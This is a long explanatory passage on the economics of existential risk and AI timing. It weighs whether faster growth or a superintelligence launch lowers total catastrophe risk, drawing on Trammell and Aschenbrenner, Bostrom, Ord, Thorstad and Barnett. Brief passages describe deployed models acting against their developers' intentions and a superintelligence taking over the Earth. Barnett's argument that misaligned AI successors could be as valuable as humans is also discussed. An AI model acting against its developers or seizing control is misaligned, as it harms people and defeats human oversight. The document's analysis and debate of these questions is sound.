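Suppose a society's hazard, its yearly risk of catastrophe, depends only on its level of technology, and the society must pass through dangerous levels before it reaches a safe one. Over 100 years, a hazard of 0.1% a year adds up to 0.1, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.1), or 90%. Over 1,000 years, the chance falls to 37%. If the society stops at a dangerous level, the hazard continues indefinitely, so catastrophe is eventually certain.

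Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise this by adding up risk over levels of technology instead of over years. With A for the level of technology and δ(A) for the hazard at that level,

cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A)/(speed of progress at A) dA.

Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the total.

This is true even if the next stage is more dangerous than the present one. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year now and 0.5% at the next stage, after which the society is safe. If each stage lasts 100 years, the chance of surviving both is 55%. If each lasts 50 years instead, it is 74%. Yet the slower society has a 90% chance of surviving the first century, compared with 74% for the faster one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this the "illusion of risky growth" in their slides. It is an illusion only over a long enough horizon, because a society that stopped at the first stage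 would be more likely to survive than the faster one for the next 300 years.

The argument also works only if a safe stage exists. If every later stage is dangerous, humanity eventually dies out however fast it moves, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that moving faster can't reduce the chance of surviving forever. They acknowledge that it can still shorten the time humanity has left. If a society could stay at an extinction risk of 0.1% a year but moves permanently to 1%, its average remaining lifespan falls from 1,000 years to 100. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also admit that, on this argument alone, people would be speeding up in the "blind hope" that technology eventually makes them safer.

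### Why the danger might pass

A temporary period of high risk is usually called the "time of perils", an idea made famous by the astronomer Carl Sagan. Aschenbrenner expects it to end because richer people give up more consumption for safety. As in Jones's model, they do so because their lives become more valuable relative to money. This doesn't require them to care about distant generations.

In Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, workers and scientists can produce either consumption or safety. The hazard of catastrophe is proportional to C^a/H^b, where C is total consumption, H is total output of safety goods, and a and b measure how strongly each affects the hazard. If both outputs double, the hazard is multiplied by 2^(a − b). When b is larger than a, growth makes the world safer even if the share of resources going to safety never changes. When a is moderately larger, the hazard rises at first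 and then falls as people shift into safety work. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have long used it to describe pollution. When a is much larger and research gets harder quickly, catastrophe may be unavoidable.

The 2024 version is simpler. Technology, A, grows at a steady rate, and a planner chooses x, the share of potential consumption that people enjoy. They give up the rest for safety, for example through bans on risky products or spending on pandemic detection. In the main example, the hazard is proportional to A × x². If technology doubles and people consume everything it allows, the hazard doubles. If they instead keep consumption constant, x falls to a half and the hazard halves.

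Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this with 2% growth, a 2% discount rate, a utility curvature of 1.5 and a hazard of about 0.1% a year today. In their simulation, the hazard rises for about another 25 years and then declines, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never destroying itself. If technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

If technological progress stopped today, the chance of survival would fall to zero, but very slowly. With the same numbers, a society that stopped would face a lower hazard than a growing one for more than a century, and would be more likely to survive to any date within the next 250 years. Continued growth would not make people alive today safer unless they expected to live for centuries.

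Eventual safety also requires people to give up a growing share of their potential consumption. In the long run, the share they enjoy halves about every 58 years, though consumption itself keeps growing at 0.8% a year. Even this sacrifice is enough only if utility has a curvature above 1. With log utility, the hazard declines too slowly for its total to stay finite, so catastrophe is certain. Curvature above 1, the assumption that made Jones's planner wary of AI, is therefore also what gives this society a chance of surviving.

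Slow technological growth can doom humanity, as can no growth at all. In the simulation, if technology advanced only as fast as the fourth power of time, the hazard would fall forever, but humanity would still be certain to destroy itself. Humanity would have a chance of surviving if technology advanced faster than the fifth power of time.

### When the steps themselves are dangerous

All this assumes that danger comes from having technologies, but it might come from developing them, as when a laboratory runs an experiment that could go wrong. A commenter called riceissa raised this objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Aschenbrenner had posted the first draft as *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019). Riceissa expected the hazard to drop almost to zero if growth stopped for 1,000 years, because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. The commenter compared the model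 to running through the rain to stay drier, which wouldn't help if the raindrops hung motionless in the air, because a runner would hit just as many as a walker.

As rough support, riceissa took Toby Ord's estimate of a 19% risk from human activity over the next century and removed AI, unforeseen dangers and some of the risk from engineered pandemics. That left between 0.3% and 4%. Trammell replied that Ord's figure covers the whole century and comes mostly from technologies that don't exist yet. Trammell guessed that if today's hazard is 1% a century, most of it comes from existing conditions such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. Halting growth might then lower it "from 1% to 0.8% or something".

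Trammell conceded that the model left out dangerous experiments. When riceissa asked where the 0.8% came from, Trammell explained that it was just "most" turned into a number. The reply shows that stopping research wouldn't remove the weapons people already have. But at a hazard of 0.8% a century, a society would last 12,500 years on average, which is a long time to look for a safer way forward.

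The later papers include this transition risk. The table shows the chance of reaching safety when the 100-year crossing, with its state hazard of 0.1% a year, also has a transition hazard of 0.1% a year at today's speed.

| Speed of progress | No transition risk | Transition hazard proportional to speed | Transition hazard proportional to speed squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of today's | 37% | 33% | 36% |
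| Half | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| Today's | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| Double | 95% | 86% | 78% |
| Ten times | 99% | 90% | 36% |

If the transition hazard is proportional to speed, each step carries the same risk whenever people take it. Going faster brings that risk forward without increasing it, and shortens the exposure to state risk. If the hazard rises with the square of speed, because rushed or simultaneous experiments are more dangerous, going very slowly or very fast raises the total risk. The safest speed, as a multiple of today's, is then √(h/k), where h is the state hazard and k is the transition hazard at today's speed. The two are equal in the example, so today's speed is safest. If the state hazard were only 1% a century, as in Trammell's reply, the safest speed would be about a third of today's.

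The conclusion changed accordingly. In the 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that concern for long-term survival "should typically motivate speeding rather than slowing technological development", but warn that the effect on transition risk is ambiguous. In the 2025 version, they focus on the growth rate that minimises risk, which they expect to be positive and think "may easily be high", though growth beyond it adds risk. This rate is never zero while any state risk exists, according to a passage that the business newsletter 2PM quotes in *Strategy* (2026).

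In the 2024 model, once people have started giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration usually lowers transition risk even if the hazard rises more than proportionally with speed. This is partly because one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases costs the same whether it protects against one risky experiment or two. Safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself lacks this advantage, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their formula gives too much weight to shared measures.

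### Will anyone pay for safety?

In the same forum thread, another commenter, Buck, quoted a different objection from the researcher Carl Shulman. Aschenbrenner's model treats safety policy as a single decision by all of humanity, which Shulman thinks assumes away nearly the whole problem. A united humanity would spend nothing on nuclear weapons aimed at itself and would have prepared for Covid-19 after the SARS outbreak. Real governments, however rich, arm themselves because they fear each other, and even the largest country gets only a small part of the benefit when it makes the world safer.

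This is a serious objection to the second half of the argument. Much of today's hazard comes from weapons that no planner for humanity would have built, so it can't simply be a sign that people are still too poor to care about safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes a similar problem in a model of competing AI firms, where firms above a certain market size race to build AGI even though achieving it has negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes catastrophe more or less likely depends on whether the market is above or below that size.

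Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result, though they think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting. They also give an example in which faster growth is fatal. In it, technology makes the world more dangerous, and safety improves only with time, perhaps because treaties and institutions take decades to develop. With one set of numbers, technology that grows as the square root of time leaves a 14% chance of surviving forever. If technology instead grows as time to the power of 1.5, while safety improves at the same rate as before, the chance is zero.

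Thorstad doubts that wealth will bring safety at all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner read Thorstad as complaining, in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), that people have mostly asserted that the danger is temporary without defending the claim. In *Summary*, a short account of another Thorstad paper, Harris (2023) reports the more specific objection that Aschenbrenner's early model attributes the danger to consumption, whereas the worst risks plausibly come from advancing technology.

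The 2024 model partly addresses this, since technology now raises the hazard directly. But it still assumes that safety measures can keep up, because people can always make the world safer by holding consumption steady and putting all the gains from new technology into safety. If the hazard were proportional to A² × x² instead of A × x², this strategy would only keep the hazard constant, and catastrophe would be certain unless consumption fell towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose the more hopeful formula because the question of speed would otherwise be pointless. That is a reasonable choice for a model, but it isn't evidence about engineered viruses or AI.

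There is a little evidence that richer societies spend more on survival. Ord estimates that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, and 300 years ago it apparently spent nothing, because hardly anyone had the idea that humanity might destroy itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the $100 million figure is far too low, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and work on smaller disasters. But rising spending doesn't show that the danger is falling.

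### Which kind of risk is advanced AI?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides list "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk. If that is right, the danger comes from switching the system on, and doing so sooner doesn't make it safer. Never building such a system avoids this danger but leaves the nuclear weapons and viruses in place.

AI that is already in use also creates state risk. As Gan points out, a deployed model can act against its developers' intentions, and it has more chances to do so the longer it runs. Pausing development prevents the risk from training stronger models while the pause lasts, but the existing models remain dangerous. Replacing a dangerous system quickly could therefore reduce risk, as long as the next system is safer.

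Gan's scenario suggests how much doing safety research first might reduce the risk from AI. It covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The risk falls to 8% if the lab first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the same development path up to a year late, using any spare computing power for more safety work. This requires safety research to be productive enough to keep the danger under a monthly limit of about 1%. Gan's inputs are a forecasting group's judgements, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. But at a baseline hazard of 0.1% a year, a year of delay lowers the chance of survival by only about 0.1 percentage points, so a far smaller reduction in AI risk would justify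 it.

The long-run argument for growth is also weaker if AI arrives soon. In the comments on Aschenbrenner's post, riceissa noted that the risk curves span hundreds of years, while people worried about AI usually think about the next 20 to 100. Alex HT agreed that if AI comes within 50 to 100 years, the later benefits of faster growth may never come. Society would face the most dangerous technology before it was rich enough to handle it well.

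In the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter suggests that stagnation might be better if today's risk is low and AI would push it very high before it fell. Suppose AI raises the risk of extinction to 5% a year for 50 years, after which society is safe. Society then has an 8% chance of surviving those 50 years. If it stagnates at a risk of 0.1% a year, it can expect to last another 1,000 years but has no chance of surviving forever. Accepting the AI risk is worth more only if those who survive it can expect more than about 12,000 good years. Stagnation is therefore better for anyone with a shorter time horizon, but not for someone who cares only about permanent survival and has no safer way to reach it.

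### Growth without the gamble

Some commentators have treated the argument as a reason to speed up AI development. The newsletter Faster, Please! ends *AI acceleration* by warning that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all", and 2PM tells business leaders that risk "is outrun". But a society that declined to build superintelligence could still develop vaccines, detect new diseases earlier and get richer. The value of the AI gamble depends on how safe that society could become without superintelligence.

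The 2024 simulation gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose someone cares only about whether humanity survives in the long run, and must choose now or never.

| If humanity refuses the gamble | If the gamble succeeds | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technology stops, hazard stays at 0.1% a year | Permanent safety | Anything short of 100% |
| Growth continues, 65% chance of survival | Permanent safety | 35% |
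| Growth continues, 65% chance of survival | All technology jumps 100 years ahead | 14% |
| Growth continues, 65% chance of survival | All technology jumps ten years ahead | 1% |

The first row illustrates the familiar claim that a doomed society has nothing to lose. If the society can keep growing without the gamble, the same person should refuse a 40% risk even if the reward is permanent safety. The last two rows rely on the optimistic assumption that AI advances protective technologies as much as dangerous ones. If it helped people design pathogens before it helped them make vaccines, the jump might not be worth any risk.

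The 35% depends on the simulation's optimism about ordinary growth. Someone who agrees with Shulman or Thorstad might put the chance of survival without the gamble at 20%, in which case permanent safety would be worth an 80% risk. But pessimism about governments doesn't clearly favour the gamble, because the same governments and companies would run it. If they can't manage nuclear weapons or viruses safely, the acceptable risk from AI is higher, but they may also build AI carelessly, which would raise the actual risk too.

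In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth reduces danger largely by leading people to adopt strict regulation of risky technology sooner. They don't use their result to oppose regulation, and they support safety measures that are well targeted and do little harm to progress in general. A restriction on one especially dangerous kind of AI could meet that test if the rest of the economy kept growing.

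## Counting every future generation

A civilisation that could last a billion years has far more to gain or lose than the people alive today. On the impersonal view, and without discounting, the welfare of someone born in a million years counts as much as ours. Many people who believe this want to wait before developing advanced technology, even though the belief might seem to favour having it as soon as possible. Bostrom set out their reason more than two decades ago.

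### The price of a percentage point

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins by estimating how many lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10^13 stars, and nearly all their energy goes to waste. He estimates that a computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second, while a human brain performs at most about 10^17. A civilisation that had settled the supercluster could therefore simulate about 10^38 human lives each century, so each second of delay means roughly 10^29 fewer lives. Counting only biological humans, with ten billion living around each star, the loss is still over ten trillion lives a second.

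A catastrophe would do far more harm than a delay, because it would destroy the whole future and not just the first part of it. Suppose that success brings a billion good years. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is then worth at least 1% of that future, or 10 million years, so it justifies a delay of that length. Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million years", since galaxies last for billions of years. He concludes that utilitarians should care about safety first and speed hardly at all.

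This assumes that nothing else can go wrong during the delay. Bostrom's general advice is to minimise existential risk, including the risk of dying out while waiting, but his figure of 10 million years leaves that risk out. The next table gives the longest delay worth accepting to cut the launch risk from 10% to 9%, if the years before the launch are worth almost nothing compared with those after it.

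| What a delay costs | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Only time, out of a billion good years | 11 million years |
| A natural extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 a year | 960 years |
| An extinction risk of 0.1% a year | 11 years |
| 3% discounting, with no extinction risk | 4 months |

If humanity already faces a 0.1% annual risk of extinction, a one-percentage-point gain in safety is worth a delay of 11 years, not millions of years. In Bostrom's later timing model, the same gain justifies a wait of only about five months for people now alive.

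The 2003 paper already contains the idea behind that later model. Bostrom writes that if nobody then alive will live to see humanity settle the stars, extinction would, on a person-affecting view, take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people on Earth. He considers this a large disaster, but comparable to poverty and disease, so preventing it would be one priority among several. He also thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of a breakthrough in life extension in our time below 1%. If existing people might live for millions of years, they have much more to lose from a catastrophe, but they also have to stay alive until the breakthrough comes, so they have a reason to hurry that future generations don't share.

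It isn't obvious how much an individual could gain from astronomical resources. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. He answers that future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and that each addition might be worth nearly as much as the last. His only support for this is that it is conceivable.

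### Never is a catastrophe too

The impersonal view favours patience but counts strongly against a permanent ban. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom lists permanent stagnation as a kind of existential catastrophe alongside extinction. Humanity would survive but never reach technological maturity, which is roughly the highest physically achievable level of productivity and control over nature. A peaceful civilisation that stayed on Earth until the planet became uninhabitable would have missed most of its potential.

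By Bostrom's cautious estimates, Earth has room for ten billion people and the supercluster for ten trillion times as many. If the two futures last equally long, the basic test gives an acceptable risk of 1 − 10^(−13) for a choice between launching now and never leaving Earth. This is higher than any figure for people now alive, and it holds even if the baseline carries no danger. But someone who counts every future generation should still wait 11 years if that would cut the risk from 10% to 9%.

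The figure of 1 − 10^(−13) relies on two large assumptions: that a tiny chance of a vast enough future can outweigh anything on Earth, and that humanity can't reach the stars without superintelligence. People who refuse to build it might still get there by slower routes over thousands of years. A ban amounts to stagnation only if it is permanent and closes off those routes.

Many people will also find it odd to call such a future a catastrophe. If ten billion people are alive at a time and each lives for a century, 10^17 people will live over a billion years, about a million times as many as have lived so far. Someone who considers that a splendid history for any species may be right to see little reason to risk it.

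### Skipping a year

Bostrom assumes that reaching the good future sooner has some value, even if safety has more. Ord questions this in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*. He imagines a burst of progress that permanently puts everything a year ahead, including science, the economy, institutions and moral norms. If life keeps improving, each later year will be better than it would otherwise have been, but whether humanity gains overall depends on how its history ends.

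In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord treats the value of the future as the area under a curve that tracks how well humanity is doing over time. Advancing progress by a year shifts the curve a year to the left and cuts a year off the beginning. Suppose a year is worth 1 today and would be worth 10 just before the end. If the end has a fixed date, humanity loses a year worth 1 and gains one worth 10, for a net gain of 9. But progress might cause the end, for example through an invention that kills everyone soon after its discovery. In that case the end also comes a year sooner, so humanity loses the year worth 1 and gains nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener gets to the great songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

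The death of the Sun and an asteroid impact both have fixed dates in this sense. Nuclear war, exhausted resources and slow decay under too much bureaucracy would probably come sooner if progress were faster. Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he insists that he isn't arguing against progress. In the example, a 10% chance that the date is fixed would let the advance break even, because the possible gain is nine times the possible loss. Ord thinks this may be a promising way to rescue the case for progress.

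Ord mentions another possibility in a footnote, in which every stage of progress has its own yearly hazard. This is the state risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. If today's hazard is 0.1% a year, skipping a year gives up one year of life and avoids a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the rest of the future. This is worthwhile if the rest of the future is worth more than 1,000 of today's years. Anyone who counts all generations and expects safety later on will value it far more than that, so growth can still lead to safety despite Ord's objection.

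His objection is stronger against rushing into a single dangerous step. If launching superintelligence is equally risky in 2030 and 2060, everyone loses the 30 years in between if a 2030 launch fails.

Ord thinks economists tend to overlook the issue because their models usually let progress continue forever or discount the future. If progress never ends, people can keep borrowing benefits from the following year and never have to repay them, which he likens to a Ponzi scheme. He would consider speeding up only some kinds of progress, such as moral and institutional progress, and perhaps slowing technology. But he compares earlier progress with later progress rather than with stasis, so his argument doesn't support a permanent ban.

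### A future four centuries long

It is also strange to expect a billion-year future while believing that humanity is in great danger. If extinction risk stays at 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries on average by Thorstad's formula. He uses this result in *High risk, low reward* to argue against the view that preventing extinction has astronomical value. If later centuries stay as dangerous as before, removing all of this century's risk adds only one century to the expected future. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% adds five years, compared with 10 million in Bostrom's calculation.

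Harris explains the result without the algebra. If the risk is high, humanity's future is likely to be short whatever we do this century, and if the risk is low, there isn't much of it to remove.

The AI gamble is supposed to do more than make one century safer, though. Suppose success would cut the risk from 20% a century to 1% for good. The future is then worth 99 centuries instead of four, and launching is better than never launching if

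p < 1 − 4/99 ≈ 96%.

Nearly all of that depends on how long the improvement lasts. In the next table, the risk stays at 1% for a time after success and then returns to 20%.

| How long the risk stays at 1% | Value of success, in centuries | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| One century | 5 | 19% |
| Three centuries | 7 | 41% |
| Ten centuries | 13 | 69% |
| A hundred centuries | 64 | 94% |
| Forever | 99 | 96% |

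An AI that protected humanity for a single century would reduce the danger by 19 percentage points, which would justify a launch risk of about 19%. To justify a risk near 96%, it would have to keep humanity safe for thousands of years, through every later invention and change of government. These figures assume that people must choose between launching now and never launching. If they can wait and the launch risk falls by 10% a year, then by the timing formula they should launch when the risk reaches about 2%.

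### Replies to Thorstad

Later centuries may be worth more than this one, with more people living better lives. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. If the value of a century grows in proportion to time, the cut is worth half of the present century. If it grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries. If it grows with the cube, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space in all directions, the cut is worth about 60. These benefits are large but not astronomical. But if value grows with the square of time and the risk is only 0.02% a century, cutting it by a tenth is worth five million centuries, so safety work looks most valuable to people who think humanity is already fairly safe.

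Thorstad thinks his opponents do better to argue that the danger is temporary. If it lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.01% a century, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 160 centuries of human existence. If it lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly die out before reaching safety. He compares someone with a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend to someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should do everything possible to survive until Monday, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

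He doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. He objects to the economic argument and also considers Carl Sagan's hope that humanity will grow wiser. Greater unity would help, since a united humanity would have twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population. But a twentyfold increase in concern seems to him far too little. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but they make up very little of the total risk. A few colonists on Mars would be very unlikely to stop a superintelligence able to take over the Earth.

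In a footnote, however, he sets aside the possibility that AI will end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the risks. The gamble's supporters are counting on this possibility, and his paper doesn't establish whether it would work. But the paper does imply that they need to argue that AI would greatly lower the risk. An AI that made everyone rich but left the risk at 20% a century would do little for the long-term future.

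Thorstad also works with one level of risk at a time, but nobody knows the true level. This uncertainty matters a lot because the safest scenarios contain most of the value. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk without AI stays at 20% a century and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.1% on its own. The baseline is then worth about 103 centuries on average, instead of four. If success would cut a 20% risk to 1% but leave a 0.1% risk unchanged, it is worth 189 centuries on average, and the acceptable risk falls from 96% to 45%. Even a 1% chance that the risk falls on its own would lower the acceptable risk from 96% to 87%.

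This kind of averaging also weakens Thorstad's conclusion. If there is a 1% chance that the danger will last two centuries and then drop to 0.01% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 1.7 centuries, or 17 times what it is worth if the risk never changes. People who count every generation should give a lot of weight to the hopeful scenarios when they decide how much to spend on safety and whether to gamble on AI. The scenarios matter to the gamble because a failed launch would destroy a long future that was coming anyway.

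### If AIs inherit the future

All these figures assume that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value. That is reasonable for an asteroid, but a superintelligence that killed everyone would still exist afterwards and might build a civilisation of its own. Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include such a civilisation.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett makes this argument in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. Total utilitarians want as much welfare as possible and don't care which species has it. If AIs are conscious, or have preferences that matter, a universe full of satisfied AIs could be as good as one full of satisfied humans. Barnett concludes that work to give AIs human preferences might be roughly neutral from a total utilitarian standpoint, though it would clearly be good for people alive today.

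One objection is that the AIs might not be conscious. Barnett answers that consciousness probably evolved more than once, since octopuses and humans both seem to have it and their last common ancestor was a primitive worm. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, something a machine could also do. These arguments give some reason to expect conscious AIs, but the theories are unsettled, and neither argument shows that the AIs' experiences would be good.

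The AIs might also care about nothing worth caring about. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, thinks people who feel warmly towards our AI successors picture them as children, but could just as easily picture them as corporations. He imagines an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe in pursuit of profit. Barnett replies that an AI could take conscious satisfaction in even a silly goal, much as a person does in owning an expensive watch. He adds that AIs trained largely on human writing would probably pick up many human ideas about what matters.

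He also doubts that humans would do much better by utilitarian standards. Few people want to fill the universe with happy beings, and most of the conscious creatures that humans deliberately bring into existence are farm animals. Even if AIs did what we wanted, he expects people would spend most of their resources on themselves and their families. These are good reasons not to assume that a human future would be ideal, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI future would be equally good.

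The acceptable risk shows how much turns on this. Let a be the value of an AI civilisation after a catastrophe, as a share of the value of success. The basic test becomes

p < (1 − B/S)/(1 − a).

With Thorstad's numbers, B/S is 4/99, so the right-hand side is above 100% if a is just over 4%. Someone who counts all generations, and whose only alternative is never to launch, should then accept even certain human extinction, because the AIs' future would be worth more than the four centuries humanity could otherwise expect. If the AIs suffered and their future were half as bad as success would be good, a would be −0.5 and the acceptable risk would fall to 64%.

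The conclusion is again less extreme if the civilisation can wait. Suppose the launch risk falls by 10% a year for the civilisation with a 0.1% annual hazard. If a catastrophe would leave nothing of value, the civilisation should launch once the risk has fallen to about 1%. This threshold rises to about 2% if AI successors would be worth half as much as success, and to about 9% if they would be worth 90% as much. So Barnett's argument removes the case for delay only if the AI civilisation would be nearly as good as the human one, or better.

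A future controlled by misaligned AIs might be better than one controlled by humans, and Barnett thinks we have no strong reason to expect the opposite. Critics reply that we can judge a future only by our own values. Our children will share many of those values because they share our genes and culture, while a misaligned AI is by definition one that failed to learn what we wanted. A utilitarian can answer that sharing our values isn't the same as having a good life, but that means risking the whole future on a question where Barnett himself finds only weak arguments in either direction. One commenter on the essay says that even a total utilitarian should want to keep misaligned AIs from taking control, but doesn't argue for it there.

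Uncertainty also gives some reason to wait. If people survive and later learn that AIs can live well, they can still create such AIs, but nobody can reverse an extinction. This reason is weaker the less likely people are to create them, and Barnett's doubts about human priorities suggest that the chance may not be very high.

### More than a loss of welfare

Barnett suspects that many people who want to delay AI care more about preserving the human species than about the people in it. He calls this view "human species preservationism" and objects that people who hold it would accept a 100-year delay in curing ageing to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A total utilitarian might accept the same delay without favouring humans as such. If waiting were safe and success brought a billion good years, they would only need to expect the AI future to be 0.001% less valuable than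 the human one. But if the annual risk of extinction during the wait were 0.1%, the total risk over 100 years would be nearly 10%, so even someone devoted to the species should refuse the delay.

Other people think human extinction would be a loss for reasons that have little to do with total welfare. Derek Parfit thought a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99% of humanity, partly because of the number of future lives at stake. But extinction would also cut short the arts, the sciences and the search for a just society, and might remove the only beings in the universe who can act for moral reasons. AI successors could perhaps complete our work in physics and make their own moral choices, but they couldn't continue a family, and it isn't clear that they would value our songs.

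Some philosophers deny this further loss. Jan Narveson argued in 1967 that if everyone freely chose not to have children, nothing bad would have happened, even though humanity would end. On this view, an AI that killed eight billion people would do something terrible by cutting their lives short and perhaps making them suffer, but the absence of later generations would add nothing to the harm. For someone who agrees with Narveson, the relevant figures are the earlier ones for people now alive.

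David Benatar goes further and argues that it would be better if no more people came into existence. He wants humanity to die out through childlessness and rejects killing as a means, so he has no reason to welcome either a catastrophe or a success that leads to a billion more years of people being born. Someone with his view should refuse a gamble to secure humanity's long future, however small the risk, unless the benefits to people already alive were large enough to make up for all the births that would follow.

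## Aversion to risk when no option is safe

Most of the life-year calculations so far treat an even chance of 80 years as equal to 40 years for certain, but few people would agree. Bostrom doubts that many would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately, and thinks some would refuse even if they were also offered $10,000. It seems strange to tell people that cautious to accept a 97% risk of death. But people who decline the gamble will die too, and most kinds of caution lower the acceptable risk less than one might expect.

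### From 97% to 37%

One reason for caution is that each extra year of life may matter less than the one before. Economists often model this by valuing x years of life at x^a, with a below 1. Bostrom uses an exponent of 0.74, based on health-economics studies whose estimates run from about 0.65 to 0.85. Suppose, for simplicity, that a person has 40 years left, or 1,400 if an AI launch succeeds. The longer life is then worth about 14 times as much as the shorter one, rather than 35 times, and the highest acceptable risk of death from the launch is about 93%.

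In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, people can be cautious even if every year is worth the same. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains this with a birdwatcher called Sheila, who gets equal pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none, an average of 50. It seems reasonable for her to choose the first reserve just to avoid the risk of seeing none.

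To value a gamble, Buchak starts with its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(q), where q is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(q) = q, the result is the ordinary average. A cautious person has a lower r(q), such as q². A 50% chance then counts as 25%, and the second reserve is worth only 25 birds to Sheila. For the launch, the worst outcome is zero years and the only improvement is 1,400 years, with a chance of 1 − p. Launching is better if

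(1 − p)² × 1,400 > 40, or equivalently p < 83%.

A ceiling on the value of a life can have a much larger effect. If x years are worth 1 − e^(−x/40), then 40 years are worth 0.63 and an endless life is worth only 1, so the acceptable risk is 37%.

| Attitude | Success brings 80 years | Success brings 1,400 years | Success brings a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 50% | 97% | 99.996% |
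| Power curve, exponent 0.74 | 40% | 93% | 99.9% |
| Buchak's theory, squared weights | 29% | 83% | 99.4% |
| Ceiling, 1 − e^(−x/40) | 27% | 37% | 37% |

Anyone with one of the three cautious attitudes would refuse Bostrom's coin toss. Squared weights and the ceiling give almost the same answer when success doubles a lifespan, so we can't tell from people's opinions about such choices which of the two describes them better. The answers diverge at 1,400 years, where nobody has any experience to guide them.

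Under either the power curve or Buchak's theory, a long enough life can justify almost any risk. Both give an acceptable risk of 1 − (40/1,400)^b, where b is 0.74 for the power curve and 0.5 for Buchak's theory with squared weights. For Buchak's theory to give an acceptable risk of 37%, r(q) would have to be about q^7.75, so that a 90% chance of survival counted as 44%. Someone that cautious would refuse an operation with a 90% chance of success unless it more than doubled their remaining years.

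The ceiling changes the acceptable risk so much because 40 years already bring a person 63% of the way to it, so success can add at most the remaining 37%. A ceiling that is approached more slowly has much less effect. If x years are worth 1 − e^(−x/400), the acceptable risk is 90%. People can therefore accept an enormous risk even if they believe that the value of a life has a limit, a belief that also serves as a reply to fanaticism. To reject such a risk because of the limit, they would have to think that another 40 years would give them most of what any life could offer.

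Haggstrom expects most people to reject the whole trade. He thinks the average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe would be worth the prospect of living to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than name even 1%. He cites no survey, though he may well be right. But caution about one's own lifespan is a poor explanation for an answer of 1%. To produce that answer, this type of curve would need a ceiling so close that a person with 40 years left would rather die for certain in 20 years than take a 10% risk of dying today. Most people who reject the gamble are probably thinking about more than their own remaining years.

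### Waiting is a gamble too

If people face the constant hazards of the earlier models instead of having exactly 40 years left, the figures for the power curve and Buchak's theory stay at 93% and 83%. The figure for the ceiling rises from 37% to 49%, because refusing then carries a risk of dying early, which a cautious person also wants to avoid. For the civilisation whose extinction hazard would drop from 0.1% to 0.01% a year, the power curve lowers the acceptable risk from 90% to 82%, and squared weights lower it to 68%.

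Caution has even less effect on the best time to launch. Bostrom adds the power curve to his timing model, assuming a 3% discount rate and a life after success that is twice as good as now. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, caution lengthens the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years and lowers the risk at launch from 25% to 21%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait rises from zero to about a year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best wait rises from zero to 4.4 years, which reduces the risk by two percentage points.

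He concludes that "even substantial risk aversion does not radically alter the overall picture". He also tries a curve with a ceiling, but sets the ceiling so high that a successful launch, worth 65 discounted years in this model, gets people only 23% of the way to it. The results are therefore broadly similar to those from the power curve.

Even these modest delays may be too long. Bostrom applies the curve to each person's average number of years, so the people in his model are wary of a failed launch but not of dying while they wait. In the simpler model without discounting, it is best to launch at a risk of 18.6% if people aren't cautious at all. Bostrom's use of the power curve lowers that to about 15%. Applying the curve to each possible lifespan instead, which also counts an early death during the wait as a bad outcome, lowers it only to 18.4%. Squared weights give 18.5%. The 40-year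 ceiling gives 15.6%, and people wait 11 years instead of 9.4.

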